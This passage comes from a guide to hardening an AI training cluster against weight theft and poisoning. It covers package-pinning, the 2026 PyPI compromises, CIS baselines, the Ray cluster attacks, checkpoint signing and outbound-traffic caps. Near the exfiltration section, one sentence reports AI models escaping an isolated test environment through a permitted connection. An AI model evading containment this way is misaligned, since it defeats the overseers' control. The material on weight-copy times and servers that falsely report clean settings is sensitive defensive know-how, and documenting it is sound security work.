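Recording the hash, called pinning by hash, is safer than recording only a version number. The common command `pip freeze` lists package versions without hashes, so PyPI doesn't count its output as a lock file. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen publishing key could have added a new file to a release that was years old, which checking the hash would have caught. PyPI knew of no case of this happening. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days.

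Pinning doesn't help if staff record the hash while a malicious version is online. Waiting before using a new release gives other people time to find the problem first. If every company waited three days, fewer users would notice problems in that time, but security firms scan new releases anyway.

Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI suggests combining it with vulnerability scanning to let urgent updates skip the wait. This exception should require a published security advisory, because an attacker can describe any release as a fix.

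### Packages that attackers compromised in 2026

PyTorch Lightning is a framework for organising training code, so it often runs on the servers that hold the weights. On April 30, 2026, its developers announced that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained malicious code that appeared to collect credentials. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reproduces their advisory, in which they tell users to return to version 2.6.1, replace all exposed keys and rebuild affected systems. The cause was still under investigation when the developers last updated the advisory in May.

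Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM in March. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but a three-day wait before installing would have been long enough in either case. LiteLLM traced the break-in to a compromised security scanner, Trivy, in its build system. The example company should therefore pin and isolate its scanners like any other software.

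*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* notes that LiteLLM's code on GitHub was clean but its package on PyPI was not, so anyone who reviewed only the GitHub source would have approved different code from what they installed.

In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve malicious packages, which reached both PyPI and Docker, a source of ready-made container images. A company that controlled only its Python packages could still have received the malicious software in a container image. According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), the affected version, 1.107.0, could also download and run more code.

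On November 17, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package, a toolkit for building AI agents. Their code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package, and the framework still worked normally. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and the second after about eight, and estimates around 150 downloads.

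That malware also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services, though the security firm StepSecurity found no confirmation that the requests succeeded. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder points out that replacing stored passwords is not enough against malware that requests new tokens. He recommends deleting build environments after each job and using credentials that expire within an hour.

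| Compromise | What would have kept it out | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Hash of an earlier version, or a three-day wait | Reviewing the source code on GitHub |
| PyTorch Lightning, April | Hash of version 2.6.1 | Approving the package by name alone |
| LiteLLM, October | Hashes of earlier packages and images | Relying on LiteLLM's own approvals |
| agent-framework, November | Hash of version 1.26.0, or a three-day wait | Trusting a well-known publisher |

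All four attacks targeted credentials or included tools for stealing them. None is known to have led to stolen model weights, but a stolen service account key could give an attacker access to a checkpoint bucket. Pinning and waiting work well against attacks like these, which people noticed within hours or days, but less well against an attacker who hides code in a package and leaves it dormant for months.

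### Reviewing changes to training code

The October attack on LiteLLM also exposes a weakness in code review. Many companies require a second person to approve each change, but if approval takes only a login token, an attacker with two stolen tokens can submit a change and approve it. The example company should require a physical security key for each approval and never let authors approve their own changes. A coding agent can propose a change, but two people should review it.

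Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a similar rule for software on Google's main computing systems. More than one person must review and approve the code, an approved system must build it, and a tamper-evident record must link the result to its source. Google introduced the rule to stop insiders, but it also helps when an outsider takes over an employee's computer.

Reviewers should pay most attention to the code that loads data, saves checkpoints or opens network connections. They can still miss problems, and a signature on a change identifies who approved it without showing how carefully they read it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that altered source code can build a backdoor into the model's architecture, which cleaning the training data would not remove.

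Training is also harder to control than ordinary software. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that staff often carry out steps by hand without recording them centrally, and that many training libraries let people add data or code to a job that is already running. If a company suspects that ordinary software has been altered, it can rebuild the program from its source and compare the result with the copy it has. Repeating a whole training run would be far too expensive and probably wouldn't produce identical weights, so the company has to record each step as it happens, including changes to a running job.

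### Allowlists for programs, libraries and scripts

Review is of little use if staff can still run unreviewed code. The allowlists in Safeguards 2.5 to 2.7 are meant to prevent this. CIS says most security products that support allowlisting can check a program's name, location or hash. The hash is the strictest check, since an attacker can give a malicious file an approved name or put it in an approved folder.

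Safeguard 2.5 requires an allowlist of programs. Training needs only a few, so the list for a GPU server is fairly easy to write, but it has to include Python, which will then run any Python script. Safeguard 2.7 closes this gap and specifically mentions `.py` files, but it applies only from IG3. A company in IG2 could therefore meet every allowlist requirement for its group and still leave its training code uncontrolled.

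Safeguard 2.6 covers compiled libraries, including those that operate the GPUs. Some training frameworks compile small libraries when a job starts, and a strict hash check would block them because nobody has approved their hashes. The company can compile these libraries in advance on the build machine. If that isn't possible, it can allow libraries from one folder that only the training job can write to, but malicious code inside the job could use the same folder.

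The simplest approach is to use signed container images as the allowlist. The scheduler starts only approved images, and the job can't change the programs inside them, though this also depends on container permissions, which are part of server hardening. An image doesn't limit code that a running program receives as text, which is how notebooks work, so staff shouldn't use notebooks on servers that can read valuable weights. An allowlist also can't stop a malicious package that the company has approved.

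### A free zone and a strict zone

Researchers may change their code dozens of times a day. If each change needed two approvals and a new image, research would become very slow, or reviewers would start approving changes without reading them. The usual compromise is to divide the environment in two, which also fits Safeguard 3.12's requirement to separate processing by sensitivity.

| | Free zone | Strict zone |
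|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing ideas on small models | Main training run and work on its checkpoints |
| Code | Any, including notebooks | Reviewed code in signed images |
| Packages | From the mirror | From the mirror, pinned by hash |
| Training data | Read-only copies of less sensitive data | Approved datasets with signed manifests |
| Weights | Small experimental models | All copies of the 70-billion-parameter model |
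| Time to change code | Seconds | Thirty minutes to a day |

A successful experiment moves to the strict zone as a code change for review. Weights from the main run never move to the free zone, and accounts in the free zone can't open anything in the strict zone. A malicious package in the free zone could still steal research ideas and small models, but not the main weights.

The arrangement is most awkward for researchers who study the large model itself, because they need its weights but also want to change their code constantly. The company can let them develop a test on a small model, then run the reviewed version on the large one in the strict zone. Researchers can also investigate many questions by sending prompts to the large model through an internal service, without access to the weights.

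Some small models also belong in the strict zone, including compressed copies of the main model, which are valuable, and classifiers that select documents for the main run. If researchers train such a classifier in the free zone, a malicious package there could influence the main run's training data without anyone having accessed the strict zone. The company should retrain the classifier in the strict zone before using it.

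The strict zone needs a quick emergency procedure, or staff will bypass its controls the first time a run crashes overnight. If ten faults stop training and each fix waits 30 minutes for two on-call reviewers, 512 GPUs sit idle for a total of 2,560 GPU-hours, less than 0.5% of the run. That delay is reasonable for protecting the company's most valuable files.

### Signing models and checkpoints

When a model passes from one team or zone to another, the recipient needs to know that nobody has replaced it. Hugging Face lets developers sign their uploads, but Chaudhuri and colleagues say few do, probably because managing the keys is a chore.

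OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has a free tool meant to make signing easier. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced its first full version in April 2025, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer lead the work. The tool can sign models of any format or size. For the example company, signing would work roughly like this:

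1. When a checkpoint is complete, software hashes each of its files and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The service account that runs the training job signs the list.
3. The company stores the signature with the checkpoint and records it in the register of copies.
4. Before a server loads the checkpoint, it calculates the hashes again and compares them with the list.
5. The server also checks that the signature comes from the expected account, and refuses to load the checkpoint if either check fails.

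The check on the account matters because anyone can sign a malicious file with their own key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the person verifying a model specifies the identity they expect and the login provider that should confirm it. Sigstore is a free service that replaces long-lived signing keys with temporary ones, so a thief has no permanent key to steal. It also keeps a public record of signatures, which might reveal more about an unreleased model than a company would like. The OpenSSF tool also works with ordinary key pairs, which suit a strict zone without internet access.

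Signing is especially useful for checkpoints because training frameworks often save part of the training state in formats that can run code. If an intruder replaced the latest checkpoint with a malicious one, its code could run on all 64 servers the next time the job restarted. About 14 failures are expected during the run, so a restart would likely come soon. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint in long runs on shared systems, but Google's tool left signing off by default because it can cause delays.

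Signing checkpoints should cause little delay for the example company. At one gigabyte per second each, all 64 servers together would hash a full checkpoint in about 14 seconds, compared with about 15 minutes for one machine. Even if training paused for each signing, all 284 checkpoints would add just over an hour to a 46-day run.

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the expected account signed them, but the model could still have a backdoor. If an attacker controls the training job, the job will sign the attacker's model. Old checkpoints also keep their valid signatures, so a server should check the run and step number in case someone has swapped in an earlier version. Signing doesn't prevent theft either, because a stolen copy works without its signature.

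A compressed or converted model needs its own signature. Signed models from outside still need scanning, because a publisher can sign a malicious file. HiddenLayer says NVIDIA's model catalogue is among those adopting the signing format, which should help companies check where a download came from.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials, the component list in Safeguard 16.4, should include the components inside other components. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite Log4j, a widely used logging library with a serious flaw. Some programs contained it as many as twelve layers down, so their owners struggled to find it. A model also depends on its training data, which ordinary software bills of materials leave out.

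On May 12, 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners released guidance on what a bill of materials for AI should include. The guidance, written by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) and announced in CISA's *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (2026), lists 50 elements in seven groups.

| Group | Elements | Example for the finished model |
|---|---:|---|
| The bill itself | 10 | Author, date and digital signature |
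| Whole system | 9 | Software components and the data flows between them |
| Models | 13 | Hash of the weights, training methods and any earlier model used |
| Datasets | 10 | Hash, source and licence for each of the 12 sources |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Frameworks and firmware, with a link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Encryption and access controls |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Tests of resistance to manipulation, and uptime |

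The elements are voluntary and supplement those for ordinary software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. They suit a finished AI system better than a training run. None is specifically for the version of the training code, so the example company should add it, along with the hash of the container image and the data mixture. The dataset hash shows that something has changed but not which document, so the company still needs its manifests.

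Chaudhuri and colleagues were not convinced in 2024 that AI needed its own bill of materials. They preferred signed provenance, a tamper-proof record of how software built a model and from what, with a separate description of the model for users. A company that keeps good provenance records can generate most of a bill of materials from them. The bill is easier to share with customers, but the provenance record is better evidence in an investigation because the build system creates and signs it during the build.

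The G7 group also says that a bill of materials isn't enough and should feed into tools that track security flaws. After a warning like the one about PyTorch Lightning, the company can search its bills of materials for the affected versions. It might find them in three evaluation images but not in the main training image. The bills of materials won't show whether the malicious code ran or what it took, so staff would still have to isolate every server that had started one of those images and replace every key those servers could reach.

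## Hardening the training servers

Signed images control what a training job contains, but the server's settings determine which systems and data the job can reach. If the server accepts jobs from anyone who can connect to it, an attacker can submit a malicious one without tampering with a package. Control 4 addresses this with secure baselines, which are approved settings that staff use to check every machine of a given type.

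The example company needs several baselines because a GPU server, a data-preparation server and a network switch do different work. CIS also suggests separate baselines for machines whose data differ in sensitivity, so the strict zone should have a tighter baseline than the free zone, even where the hardware is the same.

### CIS Benchmarks and where they run out

CIS advises organisations to start from published guides and adjust them. Its own guides, the CIS Benchmarks, each cover one product, often a single version. A Benchmark gives the reason for every recommended setting and explains how to check and change it.

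Most Benchmarks have two profile levels. Level 1 contains basic settings that should rarely interfere with normal use. Level 2 adds settings for systems where security matters more than convenience, and some of these can slow a system down or stop software from working. The levels are separate from the Implementation Groups, so a company in IG3 doesn't automatically need all of Level 2. The example company could apply Level 1 everywhere, then add Level 2 settings to the strict zone in small batches and test speed after each batch.

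| Part of the environment | Established CIS Benchmarks | What else to use |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Debian, SUSE and others | Written exceptions for training |
| Containers | Docker, Kubernetes and the main cloud versions of Kubernetes | NVIDIA's security notices for its container software |
| Cloud accounts | AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and others | The provider's own configuration checks |
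| GPU drivers | None | NVIDIA's installation guides and security notices |
| Job schedulers, such as Slurm | None | The developer's security documentation |
| Ray, notebooks and experiment trackers | None | The developer's documentation and general lists of controls |
| Training frameworks, such as PyTorch | None | The company's own reviewed settings |

CIS has no Benchmark for the products that make a training cluster different from an ordinary group of servers. It adds Benchmarks regularly, so the company should search the current catalogue before writing its own baseline. CIS also recommends a checklist repository run by NIST, the American standards institute. The repository includes guides from other publishers.

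General lists of controls can fill some of the gaps. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists eight for machine-learning development environments in the cloud. They include approved images, scheduled upgrades, and a ban on public addresses and root access (full control of a machine). Two others ban terminals and file downloads, which researchers would find much harder to accept. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* adds a rule that only authorised users may start or change a training run.

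These lists don't give exact settings for particular products. For each product without a Benchmark, the company can write a one-page record of which network connections the product accepts, who can log in, which account it runs under, which version is approved and what it logs. If an engineer can't fill in this page for a scheduler, they probably shouldn't run it alongside the model weights.

### The attacks on Ray clusters

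Ray is free software for spreading AI work across many machines. For years it had no login of its own, so anyone who could connect to a cluster could send it a job and Ray would run the code.

Security researchers reported the missing login in 2023, along with four other flaws. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, said it had fixed the other four but did not consider the missing login a vulnerability, "or even a bug". Ray is designed to run code that users send it, so Anyscale expected its users to keep strangers out at the network level. It also worried that people would rely too heavily on a built-in login and neglect the network, but it promised to add one as an extra layer.

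In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters since late 2023. They used thousands of servers to mine cryptocurrency, steal passwords and keys, and copy data from running AI jobs. Anyscale responded with a tool that lets users check whether their clusters are exposed.

The second wave was larger. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in the first investigation. The count is rough. The report gives it elsewhere as "over 200,000", and it includes some decoys set up to attract attackers. The researchers confirmed that only a portion of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised.

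The attackers mainly wanted computing power, and limited themselves to about 60% of a machine's processors to avoid notice. One cluster they took over would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. They also took database passwords, and the compromised machines held cloud keys. One server was connected to a shared drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen proprietary models, but don't show that this happened. The attackers could also have altered training data with the same control, though the report describes no such case.

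Some of this access lasted for weeks. In *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026) trace connections from one victim's machines that stayed open from September 21 to November 2, 2025, nearly as long as the example company's training run. They attribute the campaign to TeamPCP, which they also link to the March 2026 compromises of Trivy and LiteLLM, because the operations shared servers, accounts and tools. If they are right, the same attackers have used both open servers and malicious packages to get into AI systems.

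The argument over the missing login is still not settled. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labelled "Disputed". Someone filed a second entry because Ray's new login was off by default, but the body that manages such entries rejected it as not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*. No update closed the hole, so a company could have installed every new version on time and still left its cluster open.

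Anyscale was right that a cluster needs a protected network, but the number of exposed servers suggests many users never read that advice or didn't follow it. A login that is on by default protects those users with little inconvenience to the rest. Ray has since introduced login tokens in version 2.52.0 and turned them on by default for single-machine clusters in version 2.59. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.61 turns them on by default for every cluster.

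The company's baseline should include the limits of Ray's tokens. Everyone on a cluster shares one token, which never expires and is sent unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Ray's security guide also says that Ray doesn't control what developers on the same cluster can do to each other's work. The company should therefore run separate clusters for the free and strict zones. If it runs Ray on Kubernetes, it can also give each user separate permission to access a cluster.

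A private network isn't enough to protect Ray. In August 2026, CISA added another Ray flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*, reports that versions before 2.52.0 didn't properly protect Ray's dashboard against attacks through a web browser. Attackers who can't connect to Ray directly can therefore still get in through a developer's machine.

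### The settings that matter most

Most of the important settings help against both theft and poisoning, but none of them stops poison that arrives in an approved web crawl.

| Setting | Helps against | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public address | Both | Direct connections from the internet | An attacker on a staff computer |
| Login on schedulers, notebooks and trackers | Both | Jobs from anyone who happens to be on the network | Stolen logins |
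| Default accounts removed | Both | Factory passwords that attackers already know | Weak passwords that staff chose |
| Unneeded services off | Both | Flaws in software nobody uses | Flaws in software the job needs |
| Separate administrator accounts | Both | A stolen everyday login changing a server | A stolen administrator session |
| Containers without host privileges | Both | A malicious job taking over its server | Flaws in the container software |
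| Short-lived credentials | Mainly theft | An old key opening checkpoint storage | A key that the thief uses at once |
| Write access to data kept apart from read access to weights | Both, in part | One stolen account doing both kinds of damage | Theft or poisoning with the matching account |

Besides requiring a login, the job scheduler should run each job under the account of the person who submitted it, so that storage permissions still apply. If every job runs under one powerful account, a new intern can submit a job that reads any checkpoint. Only a few people should be able to change the main training run or submit jobs to its servers.

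A notebook server is in effect a command line in a browser. Each researcher should have a separate server with its own login, and it should shut down automatically after a few idle hours. CIS requires general-purpose computers to lock after no more than 15 minutes of inactivity, but locking a laptop doesn't stop a notebook running on a remote server.

Experiment trackers are easy to overlook because researchers use them mostly for charts. Many can also store model files, and if a tracker does, the company should include it in its register of weight copies. Anyone who can edit the tracker could change a test result and hide signs of poisoning.

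Default accounts exist outside the operating system too. A typical server has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its operating system remotely. The controller has its own accounts, which a program that checks Linux settings may miss. The company should check all 64 controllers separately and connect them only to the administrators' network.

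Safeguard 5.4 requires administrators to have separate accounts that they don't use for email or browsing, and 6.5 requires them to log in with a second factor, such as a security key. CIS also recommends reaching servers through a dedicated intermediate machine, which gives the company one place to record every session. If most changes go through version-controlled configuration, administrators should rarely need to log in to a GPU server.

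Containers need access to the GPUs and the fast network between servers. The quick way to provide it is to give the container administrator privileges on the server, but a malicious package inside could then take over the machine. The baseline should instead list the devices and folders that each type of job may use.

Short-lived credentials are awkward for a job that runs for 46 days, because the job has to keep requesting new ones and malware inside it can do the same. Their main benefit is that a key copied into a log or code repository soon stops working. Unused accounts are also a risk, and CIS Safeguard 5.3 disables them after 45 days, but an account last used just before the run began would then stop working the day before the run ended. If that account publishes the finished weights, staff will be under pressure to bypass the rule.

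The company can separate access to data from access to weights by letting the data-preparation account write training data but not read checkpoints. The training job can read data and save checkpoints, but not change the data. The evaluation account can only read weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists narrow permissions as a defence against data poisoning and says they also make theft less likely.

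### A container flaw that exposed the whole server

Good settings can't compensate for a serious flaw in the software that enforces them. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to GPUs, so it runs on a large share of AI servers. In 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* showed that a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to gain full control of its server, and reported a severity of 9.0 out of 10. The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA's warning that the flaw could lead to data tampering and information disclosure, which in a training environment means poisoning and theft.

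*Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that the researchers demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) dates its entry for the flaw to May 17 and lists toolkit version 1.17.8 as fixed. NVIDIA published its advisory about two months later, in July. The example company could have started and finished its run in that time without hearing about the problem.

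A year later, the toolkit had another serious flaw that could also let an attacker run code and tamper with data. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates its publication to July 1, 2026, rates its severity at 8.5, and lists all versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists version 1.19.1 as the fix and offers no suitable workaround for anyone who can't update.

Removing privileges from containers would not have reliably protected against the 2025 flaw, because the flaw was in the software that sets containers up. Signed images help more, since an attacker would have to get a malicious image approved before it could run in the strict zone. The risk is higher in the free zone, and higher still on rented servers that several customers share. The cloud provider may control the toolkit on those servers, so the company should ask which version the provider runs.

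An attacker who gains control of a server during training can also read the weights from memory, where disk encryption doesn't protect them. Thiergart and colleagues want GPUs and similar chips to keep weights secret even from the host server, but judge that current commercial chips don't fully do this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on protections in the server's main processor. Until that changes, the company has to assume that whoever controls one of the 64 servers can copy the weights that server is using.

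### One image for 64 servers

CIS describes 11 steps for building a baseline image, a ready-made copy of the operating system and its settings. The example company could adapt them like this:

1. Security staff rate the data that the servers will hold. Weights and training data both get the highest rating.
2. Engineers write the settings as a script, starting from Level 1 of the Linux Benchmark and adding the company's own pages for the scheduler, GPU driver and container toolkit.
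3. A build machine installs the operating system, its updates, the driver and the few programs that training needs.
4. The machine runs the script, and a separate tool scores the result against the baseline.
5. Engineers run a short training job and compare its speed and output with those from the previous image.
6. Two people approve the image, and the build machine signs it.
7. The cluster manager installs it on all 64 servers.

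Servers then drift from the baseline as people fix faults and adjust settings. Suppose the baseline contains 240 settings. Checking them all daily on 64 servers takes 15,360 checks a day, which software can do easily. The company can use CIS-CAT, a CIS tool, for products with a Benchmark and write its own checks for the rest. On day 20 of the run, three of the 64 servers don't match the baseline.

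| Server | What changed | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A Linux memory feature is off | An engineer was testing whether this made training faster | Restore it, or approve the change for all 64 servers |
| 22 | The firewall is off | An administrator was tracing a network fault and forgot to turn it back on | Restore it at once and review connections since the last clean check |
| 51 | An administrator account has a new login key | Nobody can explain it | Treat it as a break-in |

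The problem on server 9 is minor, but the company should still fix it. All 64 servers work on the same calculation, so one that behaves differently makes faults harder to trace and can delay the rest. To prevent a repeat of what happened on server 22, the company can have software reverse temporary changes after an hour unless the administrator renews them.

The login key on server 51 is the most serious finding, because attackers in the 2025 Ray campaign added their own login keys to compromised machines. Staff should disconnect the server and keep its disk for investigators before reinstalling anything. They should also replace every key the server could reach and check the other 63 servers for the same login key.

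The company then has to decide which checkpoint to trust. Server 51 passed yesterday's check, so someone may have changed it at any time in the past 24 hours. The company saves a checkpoint about every four hours and keeps only the three newest, plus one per week. All three could date from after the break-in, so the newest one it can trust might be nearly a week old. To avoid this, the company can keep the newest checkpoint from before each clean check until the next clean check. It would then lose at most about 28 hours of training, or 14,300 GPU-hours. Hourly checks would reduce the maximum to about five hours.

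Hourly checks would still be too slow to stop theft, since copying the weights can take as little as 19 minutes. An intruder with full control of a server can also make it falsely report that its settings are correct. Programs that check the settings from the server itself are the easiest to fool. A scanner can instead log in from another machine, but it needs administrator access to all 64 servers and would be a valuable target. Regularly reinstalling every server from the signed image removes many changes that the checks miss.

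Staff also have to protect the baseline itself. If someone changes the approved firewall setting to "off", all 64 servers will turn their firewalls off and pass the next check. Changes to the baseline therefore need the same two approvals as changes to the training code.

### Settings that slow or break training

Some standard recommendations don't suit GPU servers. The Linux Benchmarks advise against letting programs run from the temporary folder, because malware often starts there. This restriction can also block libraries that some training frameworks compile when a job starts, so those libraries should go in the separate folder that the allowlist already permits.

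GPU drivers can conflict with Secure Boot, a feature that stops a server from loading unsigned low-level software when it starts. If engineers have patched the driver themselves, the server may not load it. They can sign the driver with the company's own key, which takes some work but is better than turning Secure Boot off.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Some servers can route traffic between their internal devices through the main processor, which can block improper access. This protects against a faulty or malicious device, but it can greatly slow the direct transfers between GPUs that training depends on, so operators of dedicated training servers often turn this routing off.

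The company should measure the slowdown from each disputed setting by running the same few hundred training steps with and without it. A 2% slowdown would add about 22 hours to the run and use 11,200 more GPU-hours. That may be acceptable for a setting that closes a likely route to the weights, but it is harder to justify for one that protects users of the same server from each other if only one job ever runs there.

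A useful exception has an owner, an end date and some measure to limit the added risk, in addition to the written reason that CIS asks for.

| Field | Example exception |
|---|---|
| Departure | Containers for the main run share the server's network connection |
| Benchmark advice | Give each container its own network |
| Reason | Training was 9% slower with separate networks, which would add about four days to the run |
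| Applies to | The 64 GPU servers, for approved images only |
| Limit on the risk | The firewall allows connections only from the other 63 servers, storage and the scheduler |
| Owner | The head of infrastructure |
| End date | The last day of the run |

An exception written for one urgent run tends to become the normal setting if it has no end date. Before the next run, the company should test again whether the exception is needed, since a new driver or network card may have made it unnecessary.

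### Updates during a 46-day run

Safeguard 7.3 requires operating-system updates at least monthly, and 7.4 requires the same for applications. Engineers therefore can't put off all changes until training finishes, though they would prefer to.

The job is expected to have about 14 hardware failures and so restart roughly every three days. Staff can install a new image during one of those interruptions. If this takes all 64 servers out of use for 30 minutes, the job loses 256 GPU-hours. A planned stop just after a checkpoint loses about the same amount and lets staff choose the time.

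Engineers should test the image on a server outside the main run before installing it. A GPU driver works only with certain versions of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so an automatic kernel update can leave a server without working GPUs. The company should update the driver and kernel together and turn off automatic updates on individual servers. Software can still build and install the images, which meets CIS's requirement for automated updates. New drivers and math libraries can also change results slightly, so the run's records should show the training step at which each update took effect.

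Some flaws need fixing before the next convenient restart. When CISA listed the browser flaw in Ray on August 17, 2026, it gave federal agencies until August 20 to fix it, according to *CISA Puts a Critical Ray AI Flaw on Its Must-Patch List* (2026). The deadline doesn't bind the company, but three days is a sensible limit for any flaw that attackers are already exploiting, if they could reach the company's copy of the software. If the fix isn't ready, the company can turn off the affected service or block access to it. For a flaw in the container toolkit, it could stop accepting new images on the GPU servers and let the approved training job continue until the next restart.

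### Coding where the weights are held

The most restrictive configuration in the SL5 draft applies to "weight enclaves", the isolated systems that can read protected weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues require all code to pass testing and be signed before it runs there. In practice this rules out interactive coding, where a researcher types a few lines into a notebook, looks at the result and changes them. The rule covers training, fine-tuning and running the model, as well as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. AI models must also run any research experiments outside the enclaves.

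Hardening the training servers protects against both theft and poisoning. A thief with a researcher's login can't simply write a program that copies the weights, and an intruder can't make an unreviewed change to a running job.

The main drawback for researchers is delay. Suppose an interpretability researcher needs 25 small changes to get an analysis right. In a notebook, this might take an afternoon. With the example company's review times, the same changes would involve at least 12.5 hours of waiting, or five working weeks if each review took a day. Developing the analysis on a small model first would remove many early mistakes, but some of the behaviour that researchers want to study may appear only in the large one.

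The company could reduce the delay by approving a flexible analysis tool once. Researchers would then choose the prompts and the parts of the model to examine without submitting new code. But adding options to the tool also adds ways to misuse it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current chips can't stop someone from extracting data by combining operations that are each permitted. A tool that returns exact values from any part of the model could let a patient insider reconstruct some of the weights. It would be safer to start with one that returns only averages over many prompts, and to review each new option that researchers request.

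## Limiting what can leave the training network

An intruder who takes over a hardened server still has to move the weights to a machine elsewhere. Network settings can make that transfer slow and easy to notice, and they keep working after the server is compromised as long as a separate device enforces them.

The CIS Controls only partly cover limits on what can leave the network. Safeguard 4.4 requires a firewall on servers but doesn't specify what it should block. Safeguard 4.5, which covers laptops and other end-user devices, also requires a rule that drops all traffic the company hasn't explicitly allowed. Starting at IG2, Safeguard 13.4 adds filtering between parts of the network, and 13.6 adds traffic logs. No Safeguard limits how fast data may leave. RAND's levels include a hardware limit on that rate, but only from SL4.

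### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Many office firewalls block outsiders from connecting in but let almost anything out. For the strict zone, the company should also block outbound traffic, except for a short list of permitted connections. The zone contains the 64 GPU servers, the approved training data, the checkpoint storage and every other machine that reads the main model's weights. Each new copy of the weights would have to cross the zone's boundary to reach the rented evaluation servers, so the company moves evaluation to two of its own servers inside the zone.

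| Permitted connection | What leaves the zone | Normal volume per day |
|---|---|---:|
| Monitoring server | Logs and measurements | 1.5 GB |
| Results server | Test scores and sample answers | 0.4 GB |
| Administrators' intermediate machine | Text from login sessions | 0.07 GB |
| Image registry and package mirror | Requests for approved files | 0.02 GB |
| Name and time servers | Short lookups | 0.01 GB |
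| Total | | 2 GB |

All of these destinations are on the company's own network, and a second firewall with its own list separates that network from the internet. Traffic between the GPUs stays inside the zone, so the rules don't slow training.

Each entry on the list of permitted destinations should name an exact machine or storage account. If the company permits a whole public cloud storage service, a thief can copy the weights to their own account on that service. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes technical controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It also rejects operations on sensitive systems when they come from unapproved network locations, so a stolen login should be useless on the attacker's own computer.

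Name lookups can also carry a little data out, because they contain text that the requesting machine chooses. The zone's name server should therefore answer only for the machines on the list and never forward lookups to the internet.

Blocking outbound traffic by default would also have limited the damage from the 2026 package attacks, because attackers can't use stolen keys that never leave the zone. It does little against poisoning except stop planted code from fetching further instructions.

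Every permitted connection is a possible way out. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment through its only permitted connection, an internal package service, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. The company should therefore record each connection in its inventory, with an owner, a purpose and a normal traffic volume, and apply a secure baseline to the machine at the other end. For example, the package mirror shouldn't have internet access. A separate machine can download new packages, and staff can transfer the approved files to the mirror.

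### How long a theft takes

The company can also cap the speed of everything that leaves the zone. The minimum time a thief needs is then

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. The example model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 1.12 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending the model takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The table compares this time with those for a trillion-parameter model and for both models after a thief has compressed them to half a byte per parameter.

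| Model | Size | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 13 days |
| The same, compressed | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours | 3 days |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| The same, compressed | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

The same cap protects large models much better than small ones. At 10 megabits per second, the owner of the trillion-parameter model has 18.5 days to notice a theft, while the example company has little more than a day. To get the same 18.5 days, the company would have to lower its cap to 0.7 megabits per second.

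An intruder who controls a server can remove any limit set on it, so the cap should be set on a device at the zone's boundary, preferably one whose link physically can't exceed the cap. It should apply only to outbound traffic, since training data and system images have to come in quickly. However, a computer receiving data over an ordinary connection sends back short acknowledgements, which count as outbound traffic and can total about 2% of the incoming volume. For the 6 TB of token files, that is 120 GB, nearly as much as the weights. Staff can avoid this traffic by loading the data from disks or over a one-way link, which has no return path.

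### Alerts on total volume

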